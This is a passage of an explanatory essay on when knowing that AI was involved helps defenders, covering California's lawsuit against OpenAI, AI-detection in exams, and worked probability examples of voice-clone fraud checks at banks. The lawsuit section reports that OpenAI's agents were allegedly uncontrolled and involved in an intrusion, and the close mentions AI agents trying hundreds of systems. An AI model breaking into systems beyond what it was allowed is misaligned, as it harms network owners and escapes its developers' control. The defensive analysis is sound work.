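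Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports on what happened. The state still has to prove the allegations in its complaint.

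Knowing that AI was involved helps to identify the defendant. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models were responsible, so the state doesn't have to rely on a detector. Without that link to OpenAI, it might have had nobody to sue. But the main dispute is about whether OpenAI took enough care, and a court could apply the same standard of care to a security company whose human testers broke into a stranger's network.

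The suit also concerns who should pay for protection. Narayanan and Kapoor saw no legal way to make developers share the cost of defenses outside the model. The California Attorney General argues that businesses and the public shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. If the state wins, developers could face pressure to spend more on preventing such incidents. Other companies would still need their own controls, because a court can act only long after an intrusion.

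A suit over deliberate misuse would be harder than California's, which accuses OpenAI of failing to control its own agents. A scammer who uses a hosted model is a separate wrongdoer, so a court would have to decide how much of the harm the provider should have prevented. If the scammer ran an open model privately, the developer might never have known about the misuse.

### When using AI is the violation

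In some settings, using AI breaks the rules even if the result is harmless. If an exam forbids AI, a student who submits a chatbot's essay has cheated, and the school can't enforce the rule without some evidence that AI was involved.

Detection works better for take-home exams than for fraud because honest students don't use AI and cheating may be fairly common. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 students use AI on an exam. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.6% of the others would flag 90 students who cheated and about five who didn't. About 94% of the flags would be correct, but the school still shouldn't punish anyone based on a flag alone. It could look at the student's drafts or ask the student to explain the essay.

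The school could also make detection mostly unnecessary by holding the exam in a supervised room without phones or laptops. This would stop students from getting help from a chatbot, a parent or a paid essay writer. If the ban is meant to ensure that students do their own work, supervision achieves that better than an AI detector.

### A rule for deciding

Finding out whether AI was involved takes time and money, and it can lead to false accusations. If a defender wants to use AI origin as a sign of harm, it should meet three conditions:

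1. The answer would change the response.
2. The answer would arrive before the defender has to act.
3. AI use is much more common among harmful cases than among legitimate ones.

An ordinary scam payment usually fails the first two conditions. The bank would hold the payment and repay the victim whether or not AI wrote the scammer's messages, and it rarely sees those messages in time. AI-polished articles fail the third condition because honest writers also use AI. The third condition doesn't apply to forecasts and lawsuits because they don't use AI origin to separate criminals from everyone else.

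A cloned voice on a bank's phone line can meet all three. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 call in 1,000 is fraudulent, and that a clone of the customer's voice is present in 50% of fraudulent calls and 0.1% of legitimate ones. The legitimate clones might belong to customers who have lost their speech and use a synthetic copy of their own voice. The likelihood ratio is

0.50 / 0.001 = 500

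In a million calls, a perfect AI detector would flag 500 of the 1,000 fraudulent calls and 999 legitimate ones. A flag would therefore raise the probability of fraud from 0.1% to about 33%.

A detector that catches 90% of cloned voices and falsely flags 1% of genuine ones is much less informative. It would flag 455 fraudulent calls, including five from human impostors, and about 10,880 legitimate ones, so only about 4% of flagged calls would be fraudulent.

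Most of the difference comes from false alarms. If the detector caught every clone but still flagged 1% of genuine voices, the probability that a flagged voice is a clone would rise only to 4.4%. If it still missed 10% of clones but flagged just 0.1% of genuine voices, the probability would be about 19%. A bank choosing between detectors should therefore pay particular attention to how often each one flags real customers.

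Even 4% is 40 times the usual risk, and the result arrives during the call, so the bank can ask for more proof.

### Using both kinds of defense

The bank can combine the two approaches by giving every call the same minimum protection and adding a check when it finds evidence of AI. For example, it could require every caller who wants to change account details to confirm the request in the bank's app. If the detector flags the voice, an employee would also call the customer back on the number already on file.

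Suppose that all 1,000 fraudulent calls ask for such a change, that app confirmation stops 95% of them, and that calling back stops 80% of the flagged ones that remain. The last column of the table shows what happens if criminals adopt a new voice generator and the detector flags its clones no more often than real voices:

| Design | Frauds that succeed | Frauds that succeed if the detector fails |
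|---|---|---|
| Everyone confirms in the app, with no detector | 50 | 50 |
| Only flagged callers confirm in the app | 568 | About 990 |
| Everyone confirms, and flagged callers also get a call back | 32 | 50 |

The combined design lets through about a third fewer frauds than app confirmation alone, and if the detector fails, the bank is no worse protected than without one. It requires about 11,300 extra phone calls, nearly all to honest customers. The bank also has to make sure that people who rely on a synthetic voice can pass the extra check, or it will penalize them for using AI.

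The second design fails because the bank treats a clean result as proof of safety. Half of the fraudulent calls did not use a cloned voice, so even if a perfect detector found no clone, the probability of fraud would fall only from 0.1% to 0.05%. With the imperfect detector, it would fall to about 0.055%. Neither reduction justifies skipping a check that stops 95% of fraud.

Criminals would also try to exploit the exemption. If an unflagged voice let them skip app confirmation, they could hire a mimic or keep testing voice generators until one got past the detector. The bank might not notice for weeks, because a missed clone looks like a real customer in its records. Under the combined design, a criminal who fools the detector still has to pass app confirmation.

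A platform can remove accounts that hide the fact that the same operator runs them, whether or not they use AI, and use signs of AI to decide which groups of accounts to investigate first. Similarly, a company should revoke a stolen credential at once, even if it finds no sign of AI. It can then search more widely if the intruder turns out to be an AI agent, which may have tried hundreds of other systems.
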